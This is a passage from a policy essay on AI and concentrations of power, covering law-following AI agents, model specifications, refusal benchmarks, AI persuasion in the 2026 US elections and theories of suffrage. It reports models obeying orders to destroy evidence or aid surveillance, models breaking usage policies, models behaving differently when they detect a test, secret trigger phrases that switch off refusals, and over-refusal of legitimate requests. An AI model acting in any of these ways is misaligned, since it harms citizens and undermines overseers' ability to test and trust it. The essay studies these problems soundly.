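Forethought hopes that powerful people will support such limits because none of them can know who will be in a position to seize power. This reasoning is less persuasive to a leader who is already ahead. A president with exclusive access to the best AI would know that they stood to lose from sharing it, so it is better to agree on limits before anyone has that advantage.

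## AI systems built to refuse unlawful orders

The coup scenarios are dangerous largely because AI systems would replace people who can refuse an order. One possible answer is to build AI systems that can refuse too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse illegal orders, and that the government should have to demonstrate that they do before giving them any power. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, but in experiments many models still carry out plainly illegal instructions.

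### Henchmen and law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues compare two kinds of loyal AI agent. Law-following AI serves its user but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" would break any law if its user stood to gain more than they risked. It might still obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search.

The threat of a lawsuit gives private users some reason to keep an AI henchman under control. Governments have less to fear, because officials often have legal immunity, the state usually pays any damages for them, and a president can pardon crimes. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner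 might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person", the agent deceived the medical staff, and the state itself may be immune.

An AI agent currently cannot break the law in the formal sense, because only persons have legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds that similar arrangements already exist. For example, a Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, but people can sue it in its own name, regulators can fine it, and it needs official approval before operating.

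Some critics think that building AI agents to refuse unlawful orders would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others think it does not go far enough, since a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving the agent rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report both objections in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* and accept that agents may need some rights. Governments do not have to settle that question before using agents, because a statute could forbid officials to deploy an agent that has not passed a test.

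In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress fund AI agents for the government's most coercive domestic work, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons, only if they are built to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Agents would not have to follow every regulation, and the condition would not apply to work such as writing leaflets for national parks. Courts could also cancel directives issued by agents that would obey unlawful orders, and Congress could require the government to run its agents on chips that block uncertified agents.

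### An order to delete records

Suppose a congressional committee has subpoenaed an agency's emails about a cancelled grant programme, and an official orders the archive's AI agent to delete them. Destroying records to keep them from a congressional inquiry is a federal crime, so a law-following agent should refuse.

To refuse an official's unlawful order to delete subpoenaed emails, an AI agent needs to know that the subpoena exists and covers them. The official has every reason not to mention this, and could describe the deletion as routine housekeeping or divide the work among several agents so that none sees the whole task. The crime of destroying evidence also requires an intention to obstruct, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI system can have intentions. One way to avoid that question is to ask whether a person who did the same thing with the same information would probably have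 broken the law. But an agent that knew nothing of the subpoena would pass that test and still destroy the evidence. Someone outside the official's control could therefore keep a register of records under subpoena, which the agent would have to check before every deletion.

The official might reply that the subpoena is invalid because the committee has exceeded its powers. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They lean towards having the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. It would also help little with the many rules on the executive branch that never come before a court.

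If the agent is still unsure and wrongly refuses, the official can go to court and delete the emails later, but no ruling can restore emails that the agent wrongly deleted. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risk but don't say how much. It makes sense to allow very little when the action is irreversible.

### When a court and the president disagree

A dispute in 2026 shows how this could happen. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property and requires the White House to preserve them. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the president, concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that Congress had no power to pass the Act and had intruded on the president's independence.

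Such opinions have great force inside the government. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that presidents must interpret the law to carry it out, so their interpretations bind the executive branch. They do not bind the courts. Historians and watchdog groups sued (Shaub, *A New Low?*, 2026). On 20 May Judge John Bates held that the Act was probably constitutional and ordered most of the president's office staff to obey it from 26 May (The Standing, *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional*, 2026). The White House had said it would preserve its records anyway (Particle News, *doj says presidential records act is unconstitutional*).

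If an AI agent had managed those records and treated the department's opinions as the law, then for nearly eight weeks it would have had no legal objection under the Act to deleting them. If it had instead predicted how courts would rule, it would probably have refused from the start, because the Supreme Court upheld a similar law on Richard Nixon's records in 1977. Once the judge's order took effect, the agent should have followed it until a higher court lifted it, whatever the president said. A law-following agent that defers to the president's lawyers would be little better than a henchman, since a president can choose lawyers who will write a convenient opinion.

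It is uncertain whether Congress could require AI agents to put a court's reading of the law above the president's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it could, but want an airtight case because the Supreme Court has been sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. They wrote this a year before *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the president's control over officials.

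Deferring to courts is also risky, because one district judge with unusual views could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and also use them in training. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from taking illegal actions, and neither users nor the companies that build products on the models can override this rule. It also prohibits using the models to erode participation in civic life.

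Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Kolt points out that its short list of absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", does not include a requirement to obey the law. Anthropic says it does not intend the word "constitution" to imply "some kind of rigid legal document or fixed set of rules".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a hard constraint against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help with lesser illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic wants the model to refuse as a reluctant soldier or official might have done.

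These documents do not necessarily apply to the models that governments buy. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every model it trains for specialised uses. When Anthropic announced models for US national security agencies in June 2025, it advertised that the models refused less often when working with classified material. Intelligence analysts need such a model, and fewer refusals of this kind do not mean it would help with a coup. But independent researchers cannot test a model that runs only on classified systems, and their experiments on other models may be weak evidence of how it would behave.

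Kolt suggests that the law could require model specifications to steer models more explicitly towards legal compliance. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every AI model could in principle be required to have a constitution with a "special section that takes precedence", and he would fill that section with the law.

### Do models refuse?

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the example of the subpoenaed emails. A company's chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages that are evidence of crimes. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each model. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times and Grok 4 five times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 always refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. The experiment covers only one scenario,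 set in a company, and several of the models are now old.

A model that refuses most of the time gives little protection against a persistent official. If it refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, an official who asks seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can also repeat a request by accident. If a refusal is not in the format a program requires, the program may discard it and resend the request until the model complies.

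Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether models would help with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance and the targeting of critics. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked for ordinary programming work on software with an obviously authoritarian purpose, and all five models nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ones.

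Newer models may do much better. According to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, Claude Fable 5 passed 22 of 24 tests in which requests about a codebase escalated over several turns, while GLM 5.2 passed one of 21. These tests differ from Hall's original ones. The site also reports that DeepSeek V3.2 scored zero on direct requests, but Hall found that it resisted about a fifth of them, so the site's figures should be treated with caution.

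The largest of these experiments, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covered requests for power in general. It tested 24 models on 576 such requests and, for comparison, 192 that shifted no power but that models might refuse for other reasons. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. The latter rate rose to 41.3% when the power would be taken from a whole society.

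An ideal model would not refuse every power-grab request in *PowerBench*, because the requests mentioned no illegal methods and some of the goals could be lawful. The models answered each request once with their reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on. The models that refused the most power-grab requests also tended to refuse the most comparison requests, which suggests that general caution explains part of the result.

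Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This is reassuring for a government in which agents give one another orders, although an agent could pretend to be human. Models were also slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others.

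Telling an agent to obey the law helps only modestly. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that this instruction raised the average rate of legal compliance from 31% to 44%, and that the best model reached 70%. Every model tested also did things that its developer's usage policies forbid, at rates ranging from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

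*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that managers' demands and financial incentives each caused large failures to comply with rules among the twelve models tested. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models. An agency's choice of supplier can therefore affect compliance more than the instructions it writes.

A test that an agent must pass before it holds government power should reflect these results by disguising illegal orders as routine work, repeating them, and having a superior give them under pressure. The test would also have to stay secret and change often, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass it.

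### Vague and unjust laws

Many laws have more than one plausible meaning. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who must choose between readings that fit the existing rules equally well. Somebody has to decide whether a model should follow the wording of a statute or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows the wording will find loopholes, and that following the purpose requires moral judgment. If so, law would be no easier to build into AI than human values, a difficulty that law-following AI was supposed to avoid.

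This objection is strong for hard cases but weaker for the worst abuses, many of which are clearly illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that courts can settle disagreements about the law, whereas no institution can settle disagreements about ethics. Earlier cases give a rough idea of where a law-following agent would have helped. The table's responses are inferences and assume that the agent worked as intended.

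| Order | Legal position at the time | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Claim Robodebt repayments based on averaged income | The statute required officials to look at each fortnight | Refuse |
| Reclaim a Dutch family's whole childcare benefit over a small shortfall | The highest court accepted this until October 2019 | Obey |
| Cancel US humanities grants because of their viewpoint | The Constitution protects free speech | Refuse, if the agent knew the reason |
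| Drag South Korean legislators out of their chamber | The constitution let the Assembly end martial law | Refuse |
| Profile Americans using data the government had lawfully bought | No general statute forbade it | Obey |

A law-following agent might even have made things worse for the Dutch parents by applying the rule to everyone, including those for whom a human official might have quietly overlooked a missing receipt.

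Current models already tend to uphold rules, whether good or bad. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing why the rule did not deserve obedience. The experiment tested requests to evade rules rather than orders from officials, but it suggests that training a model to refuse more does not teach it when refusal is right. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that agents probably need some ethical limits as well as legal ones.

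### Agents that only appear to comply

A model can behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and points to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. A developer or an intruder could also give a model a secret phrase that switches off its refusals, which would be one way to build in a secret loyalty.

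Hernandez Delgado recommends tests that compare a model's behaviour in different contexts, along with monitoring and limits on its abilities after deployment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan agree that the problem is unsolved. Human officials can also lie in a job interview, but their failures are more independent. If an illegal order needs 20 officials and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty copies of one model with the same information would tend to make the same choice, so the chance of at least one refusal could be close to 10%.

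Using many copies of one AI system would be an advantage if its training to refuse unlawful orders worked, since an official refused by one copy could not find a more willing one. But a government cannot yet be confident that the training has worked, and every copy could share the same flaw. This is a further reason to use several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for the armed forces.

### Who controls the refusals?

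Hegseth complained that a company was seizing a veto over the military. The same complaint applies to refusals that developers train into their models, and Hall takes it seriously. If an official asks an AI model to help "optimize citizen engagement scoring", the model may lack the context to tell whether this is ordinary administration or the start of a system of repression. A model that refused everything suspicious would be useless for much legitimate work.

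A refusal based on law arguably has more democratic authority than one based on a company's values, because elected legislatures make the law and independent courts interpret it. This argument holds if Congress chooses which laws agents must follow and a court can correct a mistaken refusal. Today developers mostly decide for themselves. A government can also easily escape their decisions by changing supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, or by training the refusals out of a model that anyone can download.

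A legislature can change the law before the ruler gives the order. If a president's party passed a statute that allowed the police to detain opposition leaders, a law-following agent might well help to detain them. Forcing a ruler to legislate first still has some value, because legislating takes time and happens in public. A leader with a loyal majority could pass such a statute, though Yoon could not have, because the opposition controlled the Assembly. If that leader had also filled the courts with supporters, an agent that judged what was lawful by predicting court rulings would side with the leader.

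An AI agent that refused to carry out any statute it considered unconstitutional would be taking over the work of judges. Under a narrower rule, it would treat statutes as valid until a court suspends them, but would still refuse a few acts listed in advance, such as cancelling an election or stopping the legislature from meeting. These acts are easy to recognise and hard to justify, though a ruler with a loyal majority in the legislature could remove them from the list.

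### When AI writes and enforces the law

Proposals for law-following AI assume that humans make the law, which is becoming less true. A Brazilian city used AI to draft an ordinance in 2023, the United Arab Emirates plans to use it to draft national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly wants AI to write regulations. Some American judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

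Kolt expects this to weaken the rule of law in several ways. AI could produce new rules faster than people can learn them, or write judgments that nobody can understand. Rules that adapt to each situation in real time would not be general or public, so they would fail Hayek's requirement that governments fix and announce their rules beforehand. Because most agents will probably rely on a few models, the system that drafts a statute and the one that interprets it in court could make the same errors. An agent could also write lenient rules for itself. Anthropic has already acknowledged that several Claude models contributed to Claude's constitution.

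Even if every AI agent obeyed the law, AI could also bring the near-total enforcement that Rozenshtein expects. Kolt warns that this would make civil disobedience nearly impossible and that people who break a law to challenge it might face penalties before a court hears their case.

Companies and governments have long influenced the laws that bind them, so AI would not be the first powerful actor to do so. Kolt accepts this but calls the law's record in controlling companies and governments "mixed". Legislatures could keep more control by having humans vote on every rule and decide every contested case, but this would help only if those humans had time to read what they were approving.

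## AI persuasion and the 2026 US elections

Voters who object to how a government makes or applies the law can replace it at the next election, if elections still work. A government with better AI than its opponents might use it to change voters' minds, make them doubt true reports of what the government has done, or interfere with who votes and how officials count the votes. Researchers have measured the first effect in large experiments, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

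### What the experiments found

*Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of AI persuasion in December 2025. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, covered real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, people exchanged a few messages with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. In Canada and Poland, models moved people who leaned towards the opposing candidate by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than the usual effects of video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

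The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much bigger but tested opinions on policy, not candidates. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Opinions shifted by 9.4 points on average, and between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Giving the model information about the person added less than one point, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. The most persuasive instruction to the model was to use facts and evidence.

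When a model made more claims, it was more persuasive but less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A campaign that chose a model only for its persuasiveness could therefore spread many false claims without intending to.

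*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that compared AI with skilled people in almost 19,000 text conversations. These people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than AI did. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not close the gap.

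The AI lost its whole advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It normally sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. This suggests that AI persuades better by supplying more information, not by special skill at manipulation. The experiments covered only text, so a good canvasser might still do better in person.

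### From a laboratory effect to votes

The US result of about 4 points can be turned into votes for a Senate race in which 5 million people take part. The calculation assumes that:

- the campaign's chatbot talks only to people who would otherwise vote for the opponent;
- a shift of 4 points makes four in every hundred of them switch sides;
- everyone who switches votes, which changes the margin by two votes each time;
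- a third of the effect is left after a month;
- the opponent does nothing in return.

A thousand conversations just before the election would then change the margin by 80 votes (1,000 × 0.04 × 2). If held a month earlier, they would change it by about 27 votes.

| Margin to overturn | Conversations needed just before the vote | Conversations needed a month before |
|---|---|---|
| 500 votes | 6,250 | 18,750 |
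| 5,000 votes | 62,500 | 187,500 |
| 50,000 votes (1% of the total) | 625,000 | 1,875,000 |

To overturn a one-point margin at the last moment, the campaign would have to talk to a quarter of the opponent's 2.5 million supporters. If only 2% of the 2.5 million agreed to chat, it would gain 4,000 votes. Few Senate races are decided by so few votes, though a 537-vote margin in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election.

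Even these figures are probably too high. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale still prefers the same candidate. The people in the experiments had agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In a campaign, voters could close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the main obstacle, because the long, detailed conversations that persuade best are also the ones people are least likely to choose to have. The other side would also run its own campaign, which could offset some of the effect.

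Newer models may be more persuasive than those in the 2025 studies, but the *Science* study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o differing by 3.5 points.

### AI in the 2026 campaigns

In November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress after the first national campaign with widespread AI-generated advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was over 3,000 times higher than in 2024, and that 90% of the ads came from groups linked to the Republican Party. Most of the money went toward showing the ads rather than making them.

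The total's accuracy depends on how researchers found AI ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how they followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclosures and looked for visual signs of AI. They had found 164 ads by early September and called this an undercount. By mid-October they had found 220, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The count includes both ads with a few AI-made images in the background and deepfakes, which are realistic videos of someone doing or saying something they never did.

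James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target of deepfakes. One ad, described by PolitiFact, showed a lifelike Talarico as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Talarico won, but he might have won by more without the ads, so the result does not establish the claim in the title of Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

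Such ads may be aimed at existing supporters rather than undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that campaigns make them to spread among online influencers who already support the candidate, which could bring in donations. AI that talks with voters individually is closer to what the experiments tested. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that campaigns have begun to use AI for personalised messages. How many votes this changed in 2026 is unknown.

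Foreign governments used AI too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some legitimate outlets published the stories. But the operatives targeted small and medium-sized outlets around the world, so this is not evidence that they tried to change the US result, let alone that they succeeded.

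*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress. Voters therefore took Congress from the president's party even though its allies ran most of the AI ads. This is good news for elections as a check on government, but it was only a mild test. The president was not on the ballot, and both parties could buy much the same AI tools, so the Republicans' advantage was only in how much they used them.

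### The AI companies' money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would regulate them, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive,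 Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat. Sledge puts their combined spending on him at $21.3 million. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

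The industry can still claim a high success rate, because much of its money went to candidates who were certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied, boasted of winning about 92% of its races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In an earlier count, published in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the two industries' side had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided.

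Voters evidently could reject candidates backed by AI money, at least when they disliked something as visible as a data centre. It was also a bad year for Republicans, so some of these candidates would probably have lost anyway. Money given to a safe candidate can still win the goodwill of someone who will soon vote on AI laws.

### Doubt about what is real

A government can mislead people by making them doubt the truth, without convincing them of a lie. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily says the greater worry is that people will dismiss real footage as fake. An official filmed taking a bribe could claim that the video was made with AI, and supporters would have a reason to believe it.

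Deepfakes also matter outside elections. In Weingast's theory, citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree that the ruler has broken the rules. Lee Jae Myung, then South Korea's opposition leader, has said he first thought the video of President Yoon declaring martial law was a deepfake. If many viewers had made the same mistake about Lee's livestream that night, fewer might have come to the National Assembly to help.

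Chatbots are not yet much help in settling such doubts. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

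At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign ads. PolitiFact counted 16 states that had passed laws on AI in elections before the 2024 vote. Yet a study reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI. Better compliance would help people recognise fakes but would not protect genuine footage from being dismissed as fake. If viewers came to expect a label on every fake, they might also be more likely to trust an unlabelled one.

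So far there is more evidence of concern about AI persuasion than of harm from it. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which tracked online political communities after the midterms, found that the results raised tensions but did not lead to disruptive activity. Some warnings also go beyond their evidence. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) cites a fake recording of a Slovak candidate discussing vote-rigging that circulated days before the 2023 election, but claims only that it "potentially" affected the result. Altman also finds "similar dynamics" in the 2016 Brexit referendum, years before anyone could easily generate such recordings. The article's most frightening case is a fictional one set in 2029, in which AI drafts a referendum on mass deportation and wins it with 58% of the vote.

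Exaggerated warnings can also do harm, because someone who repeatedly hears that nothing online can be trusted may stop believing accurate reports too.

### Who votes and how officials count

Removing voters from the register can change a result without persuading anyone. Suppose a state uses AI to look for ineligible people among its 5 million registered voters, and it wrongly flags 1% of the register, or 50,000 eligible voters. If officials remove them all and 60% would have voted for the opposition, the opposition loses 30,000 votes and the government loses 20,000, which moves the margin by 10,000. On the earlier assumptions, a chatbot would need 125,000 conversations to move the margin as much, and the effect of the removals would not fade after a month.

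These numbers are invented, and some of the people removed would notice in time to register again. But the example shows why interference with voting is the most serious of the three threats when the government has the better AI. An opposition party can respond to a chatbot with its own, but it doesn't control the voter register, so it must rely on courts and election officials to reverse a purge.

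States and counties run American elections, so a president cannot simply order a change to the voter registers. Federal law generally forbids states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, and nearly all votes leave a paper record that people can recount. But a court still needs to learn of wrongful removals before polling day to reverse them in time. A DOGE employee signed an agreement with a group that hoped to use voter data to overturn state results, which shows that someone inside the government may be willing to help with such a plan.

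AI can also keep people from voting by accident, by giving them wrong information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports tests in which chatbots answered questions about who can vote, and when, where and how, with about 92% to 95% accuracy. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one such question, about one US adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer, and many of those would have found the right one elsewhere. That is far too few to change the result of most elections, but Spanish speakers would be more likely than others to lose their votes.

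Election officials could use AI to produce voting information for their own area. According to Bode and Groome, many have no access to suitable tools or lack the time and skill to use them. No federal law governs AI in elections, so regulation is largely left to the states.

### AI that helps voters

AI is persuasive because it can supply facts quickly, and the same ability can help people check what politicians tell them. Page (2026) reports in *AI and democracy* that, in a trial with about 3,000 people, using AI to look into political questions made participants more accurate and better at telling true from false. The gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search, so AI may add little for people who already search carefully. It could help more if it made checking so easy that other people began to do it.

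Software can help voters check on officials even without a large language model. In 2016 activists in Brazil launched Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. It can check thousands of receipts that few voters would ever read. A similar tool could compare each legislator's promises with their votes.

*Building Political Superintelligence* goes further and describes a future in which every citizen has an AI delegate that follows council meetings, sends comments to regulators and suggests how to vote. It cites research on American newspapers, which found that where local coverage was better, voters knew more about their representatives and those representatives worked harder. If AI informed voters as well as a good local paper does, officials might behave better too. However, the trial Page describes measured what people knew and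 did not track how politicians responded.

AI models have already had difficulty comparing party programmes. In Japan, they advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they had access to plenty of material from its website but little from other parties or established newspapers. Any party could try to exploit this by publishing large amounts of text for AI models to find. In an experiment with shareholder votes, small changes in a proposal's wording were enough to reverse an AI system's advice. A voter who asked only one chatbot could not notice either problem.

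### Do all sides have similar tools?

AI persuasion affects an election's outcome much less if each side can answer the other. If two campaigns run equally good chatbots and reach the same number of people, the votes they win from each other roughly cancel out. Voters might even learn something from hearing both. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that access to the most capable AI could decide such contests. In their 2025 experiments, they estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than the average combination.

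A government would struggle to keep that advantage to itself. In the same experiments, researchers took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a much larger commercial model. An opposition party could afford to do the same. It would have more trouble matching the government's reach, since a president can send official messages to the whole country at public expense.

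The company behind a popular chatbot is even better placed to sway voters than a campaign, because people come to it with their questions. Suppose 8% of the 5 million voters in the same state used chatbots for election questions, and one company supplied all of those chatbots. If half of these 400,000 people leaned towards the candidate the company opposed, and the chatbots moved them by the same 4 points, the margin would change by 16,000 votes. That is four times what the campaign gained when 2% of the opponent's supporters agreed to chat. This estimate is high, because several companies share the market and a chatbot that hid its bias would probably persuade fewer people than one that argued openly. But a government could put pressure on all the companies at once, using the kind of pressure the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

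Competition between AI companies helps voters only if voters can compare the chatbots' answers. Independent testers could ask every major chatbot the same political questions throughout a campaign and publish the differences, much as researchers already test chatbots' answers about how to vote. This is harder if a chatbot adapts its answers to each user, because testers might never see the answers that an undecided voter in a close race gets.

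## The vote when a state depends less on its citizens

An election gives people power only if those in office have to respect the result. Governments have had practical reasons to respect it, because they needed the voters' work, taxes and military service and feared a revolt. If AI did most of the work, and the companies that owned it paid most of the taxes, those reasons would weaken even if nobody changed the election laws. Whether voters would then lose their power depends partly on why ruling elites extended the vote to them.

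### Why elites shared the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled European parliaments gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to prevent revolution. The elite could offer the poor money instead, but the poor would expect the payments to stop once the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could set taxes themselves in later years.

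A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that over 20 years democracy would bring the poor 10 a year, or 200 in all. A revolution would bring them only 120, because it would destroy part of the country's wealth. The elite pays 10 in any year when revolution threatens and nothing in other years. If there is a threat this year and a 10% chance of one in each later year, the poor can expect

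10 + 19 × 0.1 × 10 = 29.

They will therefore revolt unless they get the vote. If the yearly chance is 70%, they can expect 143, more than a revolution would bring them, so the elite can pay them off and keep its power.

Workers organised well enough to often threaten revolt may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state, became a full democracy only in 1919.

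Some politicians of the time gave the same reason for reform. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced a bill to widen the vote in 1831, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Swedish conservatives defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917, then gave way in 1918 after revolutions abroad and mass protests at home.

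Women's suffrage fits this theory badly. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changing social values. They do not think British suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution, even though suffragettes bombed railway stations. This is a large exception, since women are about half of the electorate.

### How strong is the evidence?

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They could not measure fear of revolution directly, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these might encourage rebels and alarm elites at home. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform. They also found some evidence that wars led to wider suffrage,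 which fits the idea that states needed soldiers' cooperation.

Aidt and Jensen's model also includes repression, the part of the theory that AI might change most. An elite facing a revolt prefers sharing the vote to repression if

*s* > *d* ÷ (1 − *b*),

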